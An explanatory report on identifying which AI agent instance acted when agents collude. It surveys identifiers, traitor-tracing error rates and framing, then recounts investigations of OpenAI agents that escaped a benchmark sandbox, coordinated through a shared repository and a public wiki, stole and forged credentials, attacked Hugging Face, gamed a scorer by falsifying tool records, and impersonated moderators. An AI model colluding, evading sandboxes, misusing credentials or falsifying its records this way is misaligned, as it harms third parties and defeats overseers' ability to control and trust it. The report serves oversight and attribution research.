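# Identifying which AI agent acted when agents collude

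## What it means to identify the responsible agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or an email account, so that it can carry out a task with little supervision. Companies now run large numbers of agents side by side, often as copies of the same model. Attribution means establishing which of them did a given thing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as assigning causal responsibility to whichever agents and principals (the people or organisations that agents act for) produced an outcome. This is ordinary record keeping when there is only one agent, but it becomes hard with many, and harder still when some of them cooperate in misconduct or in hiding who did it.

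Suppose a company gives a thousand copies of one model the same confidential file, such as the terms of a planned merger, and has each copy work on a different part of the deal. A week later, two paragraphs of the file appear on a public website. Nobody else had the file, so the company knows that the leak came from the group, and therefore which model leaked it. But the company still doesn't know which copy to stop, whose work to throw away, or how many copies took part.

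### Levels of attribution

The company wants to find the instance, meaning one running copy of a model with its own task, context and record. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines the term more narrowly for chatbots. There, an instance corresponds to a context window (the text the model currently works from) and an initial user, which makes it roughly one chat session. The boundary is partly a matter of convention. Under this definition, a user who regenerates a reply creates a new instance, because the two branches of the conversation need not affect each other from then on.

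The levels above the instance are the model, the account that makes the model calls, the operator who built and configured the agent, and the company that hosts the model or employs the operator. Finding the answer at one level often doesn't give the answer at the next. Chan and colleagues reviewed existing identifiers and found none precise enough to pick out an instance. A user account only separates one user's activity from another's. An API token, the secret string that gives software access to a service, usually identifies a user or a device, and only within that service. A system card applies equally to every instance of a system. An agent could state its name in each request, but an attacker could copy the name. If all thousand copies in the merger case run under one account, finding the account doesn't rule out any of them.

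Identifying the responsible party at higher levels is no easier. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, describe how the victim and the model's vendor each see only part of what happened. Suppose a badly configured price-monitoring agent floods an outside service with requests. The service's operator can see the traffic but not the account behind it. The vendor has a log of model calls sorted by account but cannot see what those calls did in the world, so it has no quick way to find the right session among all those running at the time. Even a complete chain to a named legal person may lead to the wrong party. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a study of China's agent-identity system, points out that the name on the account may belong to a straw principal, a real person who fronts for somebody else.

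The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes "thin" identity, which ties an AI's action to some human, from "thick" identity, which tells AI agents apart from one another. It defines a thick agent as a cluster of AI entities with coherent goals, so seventeen cooperating copies might count as one. Instance-level attribution is more specific, because it names the particular running copy that acted. Even when all the copies want the same thing, an overseer may need this to know which instance to halt and which transcript to read (the record of an instance's actions, tool outputs and, where kept, its reasoning).

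### Who leaked, who disobeyed, who coordinated

Identifying the responsible agent can mean finding the copy that leaked, the copy that departed from instructions, or the copy that coordinated the others, and these may be different copies. Perhaps the copy that put the two paragraphs on the website had been told by the operator to publish its work logs every evening, and a second copy, against its orders, had pasted the paragraphs into those logs. A third copy that never touched the file may have coordinated them. In the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, for example, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned message board, about 700 that joined the attack, and one that sent around a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

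Ordinary logs tend to record only which agent made a call. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), agent A delegates a task to agent B, which picks a third-party skill that calls an outside service and gets sensitive data back. The log shows B's call but not that A started the task. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing agents, would have every log entry record who requested the action, which agent planned it, which agent executed it and under whose authority. A coordinating agent's log omits most of this information if it only summarises a worker's output as a decision.

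Sometimes no single agent is responsible. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "attribution laundering" for spreading an act over redundant agents until none of them is a but-for cause, meaning a cause without which the harm would not have happened. If ten copies are each ready to post the merger terms, removing any one of them would not prevent the post, so none of the ten counts as a cause under a strict but-for test. *HANSARD* proposes that investigators report cause, responsibility and accountability separately, and make each finding no stronger than the evidence allows.

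### What counts as collusion

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) defines collusion as undesired cooperation. It borrows from economics the distinction between explicit collusion, where the parties communicate and agree, and tacit collusion, where each watches the others and matches their moves. A workable definition for agents has to cover both, so collusion here means that two or more instances cooperate in a way their overseer forbids or would forbid, whether or not they agreed to. The instances that cooperate in the misconduct, or in hiding who did it, are colluders, and together they form the coalition.

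Collusion ranges from explicit to tacit. At the explicit end, agents hide messages inside innocent-looking communication, which Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) call secret collusion in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*. At the tacit end, Idowu and colleagues cite simulations in which simple pricing programs learned by trial and error to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. Language-model agents do both. In a simulated market, *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) classed about 21% of the agents' misaligned emails as explicit or tacit collusion. The study had the agent's reasoning for 218 flagged cases of misalignment, and that reasoning explicitly confirmed a bad intent in only 33. Those 33 were concentrated in collusion, so the share is probably higher for collusion, but a definition that required a written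 plan would still miss many cases.

If collusion is defined broadly, coincidence can be mistaken for it. A thousand copies of a model with the same weights and the same file will often do the same thing. If forty of them separately paste the merger terms into a public search engine, those are forty independent leaks. The copies are colluding only if each one's conduct depends on what the others do or on what it expects them to do. Expectations matter because copies of one model may settle on the same choice by each predicting what a copy of itself would pick, which Idowu and colleagues count as a route to tacit collusion. A message log can't distinguish this from coincidence, because the copies exchange no messages in either case.

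### Evidence, and two ways of getting it wrong

An overseer can use four kinds of evidence. It can plant marks in advance, for instance by giving each copy of the agent a slightly different version of the file, so that any leaked passage carries the codeword (the string of marks) of the copy that received it. It can keep records during the work, including transcripts and the credentials each agent used, which are keys, tokens or passwords that a system accepts as proof of who is acting. It can look for behavioural fingerprints, which are unplanted traits of style or conduct that help tell models apart. If it has access to the model's internals, it can also examine the activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, for signs of deception or a shared plan.

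Any of these can fail by naming an agent that was not in the coalition (a false accusation) or by failing to name one that was (a missed colluder). Cryptographers who study how to trace pirated films and software have defined both errors formally. In *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (2011), an accusation succeeds if it names no innocent user (soundness) and at least one guilty one (completeness). By that standard, an investigation that finds one colluder out of ten and accuses no innocent agent has succeeded, which may be enough for a film distributor. In *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues set the two error rates independently and cut the length of the code by more than half for uses that can tolerate a high rate of misses. The merger company can tolerate fewer misses, because the nine colluders it missed are still running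 and still have the file.

In framing, a coalition deliberately produces evidence that points to an innocent agent. Boneh and Shaw, in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, showed that recipients of marked copies can compare them to find and alter the marks. As the textbook chapter *Frameproof Codes* explains, they also defined a code as *c*-frameproof if no coalition of up to *c* users can frame anyone outside it. Credentials carry a similar risk. Chan and colleagues warn that an attacker could run an agent under someone else's ID, leaving innocent users unable to rebut the accusation, and they advise against treating an ID as conclusive. Framing also makes error rates measured on honest runs unreliable, because a test that wrongly flags one agent in a hundred on those runs may flag a framed agent every time.

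### Why a good test can name mostly innocent agents

Suppose ten of the thousand copies colluded in the merger leak, and the company has a test that catches 90% of colluders and wrongly flags only 1% of innocent agents. It runs the test on everyone. On average it catches 9 of the 10 colluders. It also flags 1% of the 990 innocents, which is 9.9 agents. Of the roughly nineteen agents named, fewer than half (48%) are guilty. In general, with *n* agents, *k* colluders, a detection rate *s* and a false-flag rate *f*, the guilty share of those named is about

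$$\frac{ks}{ks+(n-k)f}$$

The share falls quickly as the coalition shrinks. With a single leaker, the same test flags about eleven agents, and each has about an 8% chance of being the leaker.

The company therefore needs a much lower error rate per agent. A false-flag rate of 0.01/990, or about 1 in 100,000, holds the expected number of false accusations across 990 innocent agents to 0.01. The chance of accusing any innocent agent is then at most 1 in 100, even if errors are correlated, as they may well be among copies of one model. *Dynamic Tardos Traitor Tracing Schemes* (2011) divides the error among *n* users in the same way. If each innocent user's risk of being accused is at most ε/*n*, the probability that no innocent user is accused is at least 1 − ε.

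Current detectors are far from achieving this. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) tested several ways of detecting collusion from activations. One caught every case in which agents hid messages in ordinary text, at a false-positive rate of 1%. In another setting, without hidden messages, the best method caught 38% at the same false-positive rate, and the researchers had explicitly told those agents to collude. If the company's test did no better, it would flag about four colluders and ten innocent agents.

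It is also hard to show that a test is good enough. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) evaluates monitors that raise an alarm and name suspects, allowing false alarms in at most 1% of honest episodes. It reports results at 0.1% only where it has enough honest episodes to measure them. Both limits apply to a whole group's episode, which is stricter than applying the same rate to each agent. But they cover only groups in which nobody colludes, so they don't limit how many innocent agents a monitor names alongside real colluders. To establish by experiment, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is at most 1 in 100,000, an overseer would need around 300,000 honest runs without a false flag. Those runs would also have to include innocent groups that resemble colluders. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* includes such groups, with agents that coordinate honestly in a private channel and agents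 that refuse an instruction to collude. The agents that refuse have the incriminating message in their transcripts even though they have done nothing wrong.

### Why agents are harder to tell apart than people

Human investigators rely on the fact that bodies differ and persist. Even courts struggle when two bodies are too alike to tell apart. *How to Count AIs*, by Arbel and colleagues, mentions a Brazilian paternity case in which a DNA test could not separate identical twins, neither twin would admit to being the father, and the court ordered both to pay child support. Instances of one AI model pose the same problem on a much larger scale, because they have identical weights and so share every trait that comes from those weights. An operator can also copy an instance together with its entire conversation, so that the two copies share a past up to the moment of the split. If instances read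 and write a common memory, knowing a secret is no evidence that an instance was the one that found it. Many instances also exist only for the length of a task. In the fictional case that opens the paper, an AI assistant and its helpers break into a defence contractor's network, and some of the helpers have been gone for months by the time the FBI arrives.

Shared goals make the responsible agent harder to identify. Arbel and colleagues imagine twins, Anna and Betty, who are each content as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to everything Betty does, so that Betty can carry on. A confession from one copy of a model is suspect for the same reason if the copies care about the outcome but not about which of them survives. Idowu and colleagues' list of open problems in controlling collusion includes the "attribution problem" and "identity fluidity", the ease with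 which anyone can fork or modify an agent.

There is no agreement on what counts as an individual AI agent. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) weighs several candidates, including the model, the hardware running it, the model as it runs in a single conversation, and a thread that passes a conversation from one model to another. The last two differ whenever a system switches models partway through, so one transcript may contain the work of two models. Overseers can settle this by convention, giving each instance an identifier, though the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged such schemes to be at an early stage. Familiarity with the agents' behaviour cannot settle it. The subtitle of *This Is So Claude!* (2026) refers to recognising an AI's character "without reidentification", and behavioural fingerprints have the same limit: a reader may correctly recognise a model's manner in a leaked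 message without being able to say which copy wrote it. In the merger case, the company knew the model from the start, so recognising its manner would not have identified the copy responsible.

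## How investigators traced 1,200 agents after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent had to break into an assigned program and bring back a "flag", data that proves the break-in worked. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026), no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

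OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), and did not intend them to communicate. But they all installed software from one shared package repository, and some of them found that they could leave text there for others to read. From 8 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the repository as a message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. These counts come from METR, whose two investigators worked with a third from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Most of the attackers were looking for clues about how ExploitGym scored its tasks. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

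### Tracing the attack to OpenAI

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July in a blog post that described "tens of thousands of automated actions", according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). OpenAI had not yet connected the attack with its own agents. It contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only to ask, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data.

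On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity around the package repository. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and began shutting the benchmark down, but they had not yet seen a connection to Hugging Face. They found one on 20 July. The agents had found credentials exposed online for somebody else's account on an outside service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, and had been keeping files in that account. The responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its own response to the attack. Its investigators had also come across the hostname of OpenAI's package repository and the same Organization 1 account.

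The matching credentials and the matching Organization 1 account would each have been weak evidence alone. The agents had found some of their Hugging Face credentials on the open internet, where another attacker could have found them too, and anyone with the leaked login could have used the Organization 1 account. The matching hostname was harder to explain another way, and coincidence is a poor explanation for all three matches. Investigators needed both companies' records to see the matches, much as in Chocron and colleagues' example of the price-monitoring agent, where the victim and the vendor each see half of what happened.

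OpenAI had traced similar conduct to the right benchmark three weeks earlier. On 27 June, an alert about a port sweep (a systematic search of a network for open connections) led responders to an ExploitGym evaluation that was using the repository as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The delay in July was therefore only partly a failure of attribution, because OpenAI had correctly identified the evaluation in June and had not acted on it.

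### Why access logs could not separate the agents

The next step would be to look up which agent had made each request to the repository. A request log normally records the account behind each request, but OpenAI had given many of its research workloads the same credential, so every agent that used it would have appeared in the log as the same user. OpenAI lists "insufficient attribution or visibility into a model's network actions" among the risks its network controls were meant to prevent, and a shared credential makes that problem almost certain.

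Strictly speaking, the shared credential explains only the period before the attack. Agents had been leaving each other messages in the repository since May. On 26 June, some of them used the shared credential and a software flaw to gain administrator rights. OpenAI took the repository offline on 5 July, removed the shared credential from new workloads and brought up a clean copy the next day. This closed one route to administrator rights but didn't give each agent its own identity. The new repository still answered some requests without a login, and within days the agents had a new message board. One of them reasoned: "Shared board unauthenticated, names can be posted by anyone."

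In Hugging Face's logs, the agents' requests would appear to come from real users, because the agents used access tokens that those users had accidentally exposed. This is credential laundering, or acting through borrowed, stolen or newly made credentials, which leaves the action recorded under someone else's name. Concealment need not be the aim. METR describes an agent that chose one stolen token over another because the account looked more established, and so more likely to get approval for a restricted dataset. Once an agent had posted a token to the board, any of several hundred others could use it. Agents also sent traffic through a machine that an unrelated customer was renting from the cloud company Modal, which added another party who could be mistaken for the source of the attack.

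The agents borrowed credentials and also created new ones. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created in the repository.

### Rebuilding the record from transcripts

METR and Redwood therefore worked from the transcripts. If an instance's transcript contains the command that posted a message, that instance wrote the message, whatever name the message carries. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and used about $400,000 worth of model access that OpenAI provided free.

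The investigators began with a copy of the board. It held about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million started with "zz", a prefix the agents used so that their messages would appear at the top of a listing. Most of these entries were fragments of files that agents had cut up to fit the board's length limit. After grouping the fragments, the investigators had roughly 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages.

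Next, the investigators needed the transcripts of the agents that wrote those messages, but the first selection was badly incomplete. OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test the selection, METR drew 100 messages at random. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could find the writers of only three. OpenAI searched harder and found six. OpenAI then repeated the test on about 300 attack messages and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. A list of culprits drawn from those 285 transcripts would have left out most of the colluding agents, and the transcripts alone would not have revealed the gap.

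For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule. It searched all ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the board's location followed by "zz". This gave 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the earlier set and brought the total to about 1,300. The search includes agents that only read the board, and it can miss agents that communicated by other means. OpenAI estimates that this one location held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that passed through the repository, and METR's own scans suggested that only a small part of the agents' communication happened elsewhere, for example through files swapped on outside services.

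METR then repeated the tracing test on 100 new messages. An AI analysis agent searched every transcript for the exact action in which an agent wrote each message, and tried other methods when that failed. It found the action for 93 messages. For six more, it found only the agent that had probably written the message or a script that posted it. In most of these six cases, the transcript stopped too early, or the agent's container (the isolated environment it ran in) had reset and wiped part of the record. The analysis agent did not find an author for the remaining message.

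From this, METR concludes that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity in those days, but that the transcripts contain only a bit over 90% of it. So an investigator could usually identify which agent acted even when the transcripts didn't include the act. The first figure is about as strong as a sample of 100 allows, because with one miss in 100, a standard binomial calculation shows that the true miss rate could be as high as 4.7% at 95% confidence. Even a 1% miss rate would leave more than 600 of the 63,000 messages without an identified author.

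Investigators could not have filled these gaps by asking the agents, because a reset returned an agent's memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the board. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from an agent in this position. It later reasoned about seeing messages under its name that it did not remember sending, and it might honestly have denied writing them if asked.

The investigators also had to rebuild the order of events, because the transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no time for each action. They looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for instance by running a clock command, and assumed that the actions between those moments were evenly spaced. To check the method, they hid each known time in turn and estimated it from the nearest known times. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within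 five minutes, though the largest error was about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, which makes this test easier than the real task, so OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions. The ten times that agents had seen were accurate to within seconds, and the ten estimated times were accurate to within a few minutes.

Precise times matter most when investigators need to know which agent did something first. METR credits one agent with the first widely discussed method for falsifying records, but its reconstructed times show at least three other agents acting slightly earlier. METR can't tell whether those three were first or the times are wrong.

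### What investigators could pin on single agents

The investigators could name a single agent instance for each of the main turning points. OpenAI's report usually identifies agents only by model, so connecting the two accounts means matching events by time. Times below are in UTC.

| Event | METR | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the main board, 8 July | PHASEONE10841, first message about 23:00 | Unnamed agent, first write at 16:01 |
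| Discovery of Hugging Face credentials, 10 July | 38148c, about 09:40, two working credentials | Agent of the internal model, 09:41, 14 credentials |
| First disclosure of data from a Hugging Face server, 11 July | 38148c, about 04:40 | Agent of the internal model, 04:38 |
| First code run on a Hugging Face server, 11 July | JAN183411, about 16:00 | Unnamed agent, 16:07 |

OpenAI and METR date the board's start seven hours apart, probably because they define the start differently. According to METR, the founder created test entries about seven hours before it posted anything meant for others to read, so OpenAI may be dating the first entry and METR the first message.

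The number of credentials is harder to reconcile. The reported times are a minute apart, so both reports must describe the same discovery, but METR counts two working credentials and OpenAI counts 14, all with permission to write to Hugging Face. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check its claims. The number affects how many Hugging Face accounts the agents could have acted through, and so how many innocent users might appear in Hugging Face's logs, but not who found the credentials.

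The reports also differ in how they attribute the attack to agents. OpenAI writes that "an instance" of its internal model was responsible for the principal chain of compromise, from reading files on production servers to taking private data. In METR's account, different agents took the first steps, and hundreds of others were working on the same problem when JAN183411 solved it. OpenAI may be using "instance" loosely. If it isn't, one of the accounts attributes too much or too little of the attack to a single agent.

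Instance-level records also show more of each agent's conduct. Agent 38148c found the credentials and opened the first breach. When another agent later asked the board for permission to email a real dataset owner through the hijacked Modal machine, 38148c vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the other agent dropped it. An overseer who knew only which model was involved would not know that the same copy had opened the breach and vetoed the email.

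The coalition's membership is much less certain than these individual findings. The figure of 700 attackers comes from a sweep in which GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read every transcript and flagged agents that attacked Hugging Face or did something clearly instrumental to the attack, such as searching the internet for exposed credentials. An agent that searched and found nothing could therefore count as an attacker. Similar sweeps wrongly flagged some agents and missed others. One looked for agents that had considered alerting a human and returned ten hits, of which only three to six were real. Another looked for falsified records and missed those of PHASEONE10841, the founder of the board. The figure of 700 is a reasonable estimate of the coalition's size, but being flagged is weak evidence that a particular agent belonged to it.

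The investigators could give only the share of agents that ran on each model. METR attributes about 95% of the attacking agents to the unreleased internal model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol was more common on the board, with 122 of the 1,196 matching transcripts, or about 10%. But OpenAI ties some acts to single Sol agents. One repeated the method for running code on a Hugging Face server, and another used a credential from the board to read ten protected rows of a dataset.

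### Self-chosen names and inherited work

The agents chose all the names above for themselves. METR's investigators were unsure at first whether a name on the board always referred to the same agent. Once they had the larger set of transcripts, they could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that each name usually referred to one agent, with occasional cases of mistaken identity.

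Agents often built their names from their task numbers, so agents with the same task had nearly the same name. Three that were probably working on one task called themselves 23619B, 23619E and 23619F. About ten hours after the founder, PHASEONE10841, started the board, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. It also called itself PHASEONE, but with a different ending to distinguish itself from the founder. METR prints that name as PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted the second half. Until their third visit, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, rather than the name of a leading coordinator.

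The founder then handed over its work by sending the newcomer a file of notes and findings. The newcomer thanked its "predecessor" and carried on, so some of what PHASEONE[big] did continued another agent's plan. Style, knowledge and wording would be poor evidence for telling the two apart, because the newcomer had read the founder's notes and both probably ran on the same weights.

A message could also carry the wrong name by accident. On 13 July an agent admitted on the board that it had posted under another agent's name and so triggered an action it had not intended. Some agents responded by signing their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 had published keys and signed 429 messages, less than 1% of the board's total, so the signatures were little help to anyone tracing the attack.

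### Who is responsible for delegated work

PHASEONE[big] sent hundreds of assignments. Its share of all assignments on the board fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July as others took over. These percentages are rough because METR compared two ways of deciding which messages were assignments. Agents that took on its work often passed parts of it to others. METR traced 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received an assignment that led back to PHASEONE[big]. If the same share held for all 1,200 agents, its instructions would have reached about 360 of them, though a sample of 30 is compatible with anything from about 180 to 590. Receiving an assignment also doesn't show that an agent carried it out.

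The theft of data from Hugging Face began on 9 July, when PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset on the site and asked the board whether anyone had credentials. A day later 38148c found some. Its reasoning included the words "Need immediately report to MARB", from which METR infers that an agent called MARB051 had given it the job. The investigators describe this link as likely. After 38148c's first breach, MARB051 set up a place on the board to organise the attack, and hundreds of agents joined. A log of the kind that *SARC* proposes would record this chain directly, so investigators would not have to infer the link between 38148c and MARB051 from a few words of reasoning.

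In another project, an agent called 49903 suggested leaving behind a script that would report on the scoring program after the agent itself had finished. It then judged the risk to its own task too high and deleted its script. PHASEONE[big] revived the idea and put other agents in charge of finding volunteers. About half a dozen agents gave technical help to one volunteer, URI23816B. After URI23816B had submitted its task, its script posted part of the command that started the scoring program. Tracing that message to its author leads only to URI23816B, although other agents had conceived the project, assigned it and built most of it.

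Most agents joined the attack without an order. METR had analysis agents classify why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour. The reasons included an assignment or division of labour for only 25 agents, and an interest in the scoring program for 97. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, stopping the coordinators would have made the attack less organised without removing the motive for it.

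### Falsified and missing records

The investigation relied on transcripts, but at least 96 of them, about 7%, contain falsified tool records. These records show a different command from the one the agent ran, or an output that the command never produced. The agents treated falsifying records as a shared research project and published their methods on the board. They thought an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them if they had obtained their flags improperly, but OpenAI had not switched on any such check.

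All the falsifications METR found were small tests and easy to spot, such as a command to print "REAL" that appeared to return "SPOOFTEST". The agents' preparations were visible earlier in the same transcripts, as was their reasoning, which they made no effort to falsify. METR found no agent that had managed to alter earlier parts of its transcript. The count of 96 is a minimum, because the sweep behind it missed known cases and better falsifications would have been harder to find. These agents were trying to fool a scoring program, and a coalition trying to fool a human investigator would have had more reason to hide its preparations and keep its intentions out of its reasoning.

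OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, but METR found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. Both can be true if graders and monitors use a separate log, or if OpenAI is describing a different set of attempts. Otherwise one of them is wrong. Which of these is true affects how far investigators can trust a transcript as evidence against the agent it describes.

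The board might have been altered too. By the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it and could probably have deleted or edited messages. METR saw agents try this earlier and fail. It considers large changes unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to make them.

### Objections to the investigation

The most troubling weakness is that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. Critics argued that this method would fail where it mattered most, when models deliberately protected one another. METR's investigators concede that they were not robust to deception by their analysis agents and might not have detected it. They caught no lies, but they found that Sol was biased, often adopting the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an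 agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change under a harmless-looking description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem.

The investigators defend using Sol on practical grounds, because three people could not have read more than a thousand transcripts in six days, when many were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). That is a good reason to use an AI model, but a weaker reason to choose Sol. A model from another developer would not have shared weights with any of the suspects, although it might have had other biases. The most reliable findings are those the investigators could check against other evidence, such as the exact command that posted a message. Judgements about motive and intent depended much more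 on how Sol interpreted the transcripts.

Critics also questioned the investigation's independence, since OpenAI chose the dates and questions, supplied the data and could redact the result. METR replies that it took no payment apart from free model access, that it marked the redactions it considered important, and that OpenAI twice invited the team back with better data. The second return visit raised coverage from roughly 30% to over 90%, which gives some support to that last point. METR also admits that it considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from allowing such investigations in future, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its main claims.

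Criticisms of the investigation's scope are harder to answer. The investigators could not question the internal model that made up 95% of the attackers, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, or what agents did inside OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI's report covers more of these topics but offers less evidence that an outsider could check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the report contains essentially no verbatim model reasoning. METR itself could print only thirty raw excerpts and paraphrased the rest. Even so, excerpts like the one about reporting to "MARB" show why the investigators connected one agent with another.

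### Keys that outlived their makers

Most of the agents on the board, including all eleven that METR ranked as the attack's main coordinators, had stopped running by early on 12 July for unknown reasons. Their work remained in the repository. On 13 July, other agents stole the key the repository used to sign access tokens and forged administrator credentials with it.

Six days later, agents in a separate test run found material the earlier agents had left behind, including stored key material and code for forging credentials. They used it to make a new administrator credential, which the repository accepted. OpenAI says these agents were copies of a different internal model, with different post-training (the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour). Their credential would have looked like any other valid administrator's in the repository's log. An investigator who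 traced the forging code to the agents that wrote it would have named agents that did not carry out the new break-in, and perhaps the wrong model.

Whether the two groups colluded is debatable. The later agents depended on what the earlier ones had done, but the two groups need not have agreed on anything, and the earlier agents may never have expected a successor. METR's estimate that 95% of the attackers came from one model doesn't cover the 19 July break-in, which fell outside the dates METR examined. OpenAI did not have to settle whether the groups had colluded before it responded. By 23 July it had shut down all workloads that used this family of internal models, whether or not a given copy had taken part.

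## What outsiders could infer from public traces

METR could name individual agents because OpenAI gave it their transcripts. Researchers who studied another group of OpenAI's agents had no transcripts or record of the agents' reasoning, only what the agents had left on public websites. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd et al., 4 September 2026) reported about 18,000 posts by AI agents, most of them on DseWiki, a little-used German-language wiki for programmers. The agents had to look up facts on the web within a time limit, and they used the wiki to ask for answers, pool their results and share ways around their restrictions. According to Reuters, the researchers found the posts in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agent activity.

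### Linking the posts to one group

The wiki's edit history preserved most of the posts, including text from pages that moderators had since deleted. People had edited DseWiki only 20 times in the previous decade, or about 0.2 times per six weeks, so nearly all the edits in May and June must have come from the agents or from moderators cleaning up after them. But the history has gaps. DseWiki keeps every edit over 64 characters, so shorter posts, such as a bare answer, may be missing.

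Outsiders could link the posts by the content of the tasks. An agent usually had to answer five questions in a row. In one example, the agents believed they had 15 minutes 44 seconds for the first question, a wait of 43 minutes 30 seconds before the next, and much tighter limits from then on. Posts that follow this schedule very probably come from the same evaluation or training run (the researchers weren't sure which). TechSpot notes that some agents received questions that others had already answered, which made the board useful to them.

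The timing of the posts suggests that the agents were responding to one another. On 20 June, an agent posted a way around a network restriction, and 14 minutes later another claimed to have used it. If the claim is true, this was collusion rather than coincidence, because the second agent acted on what the first had written.

Other investigators used the same clues to find more sites. Within hours of the report, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller gave the data to an AI agent and told it to look for the posters' odd names and reused phrases, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Reuters reviewed findings from six investigators or groups, many of whom had matched strings of data on the wiki with identical strings posted elsewhere at around the same time. A matching string is good evidence that two posts are connected,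 but weaker evidence that they came from the same group, since any agent that had read the wiki could have copied it.

The choice of site is poor evidence of who the agents were. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, recounts that the researchers asked Kimi K3, another developer's model, which kinds of site agents might be able to write to. Its answers led them to the type of wiki software that DseWiki uses. Agents from several companies could have ended up on the same wiki independently.

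### Linking the group to OpenAI

*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher and OAIResearchMar26. Anyone can choose such a name, so a rival could have framed OpenAI, though it would have had to write thousands of posts about obscure statistics on a site that almost nobody read. Another developer's model might also have mistakenly described itself as OpenAI's if it had learned from enough of ChatGPT's output.

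Some of the agents also posed as the wiki's moderators, so the posters were willing to lie about who they were. The site's owner could expose a false moderator because the owner knew the real ones, but nobody outside OpenAI had a list of its agents to check the other names against.

Network addresses gave a little more support. TechSpot says the researchers' evidence included traffic from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and page requests made by ChatGPT. But anyone can rent a machine on Azure or ask ChatGPT to open a page. Von Arx and colleagues also found agents using addresses from the cloud companies AWS and DigitalOcean, and from Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. A cloud address identifies the company that owns the machine but not the customer using it.

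Visits from OpenAI's own addresses are much harder to fake, but they are evidence of who read the wiki rather than who wrote on it. The first came on 21 June. On 26 June, 33 OpenAI-related addresses visited, and that day accounts for 30% of the activity the researchers attribute to people at OpenAI. The visits are strong evidence that OpenAI knew about the board, but weaker evidence that the agents were OpenAI's, because a company would also want to look at a wiki where strangers were posting under its name.

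The sudden stop is more telling. The agents had edited the wiki on 26 of the previous 30 days, but they stopped on 22 June, the day after OpenAI's first visit. The researchers concluded that OpenAI had probably intervened. If the visit and the stop were unrelated, and the stop was equally likely to fall on any day in a 30-day period, the chance of it falling on the day of the visit or the day after would be about one in fifteen. A hoaxer could also have seen OpenAI's visit, because the wiki publishes its visitors' addresses, and timed the stop to match. Agents returned on 1 and 2 July with a burst of edits on a different topic, which might mean that OpenAI had ended one run but not another.

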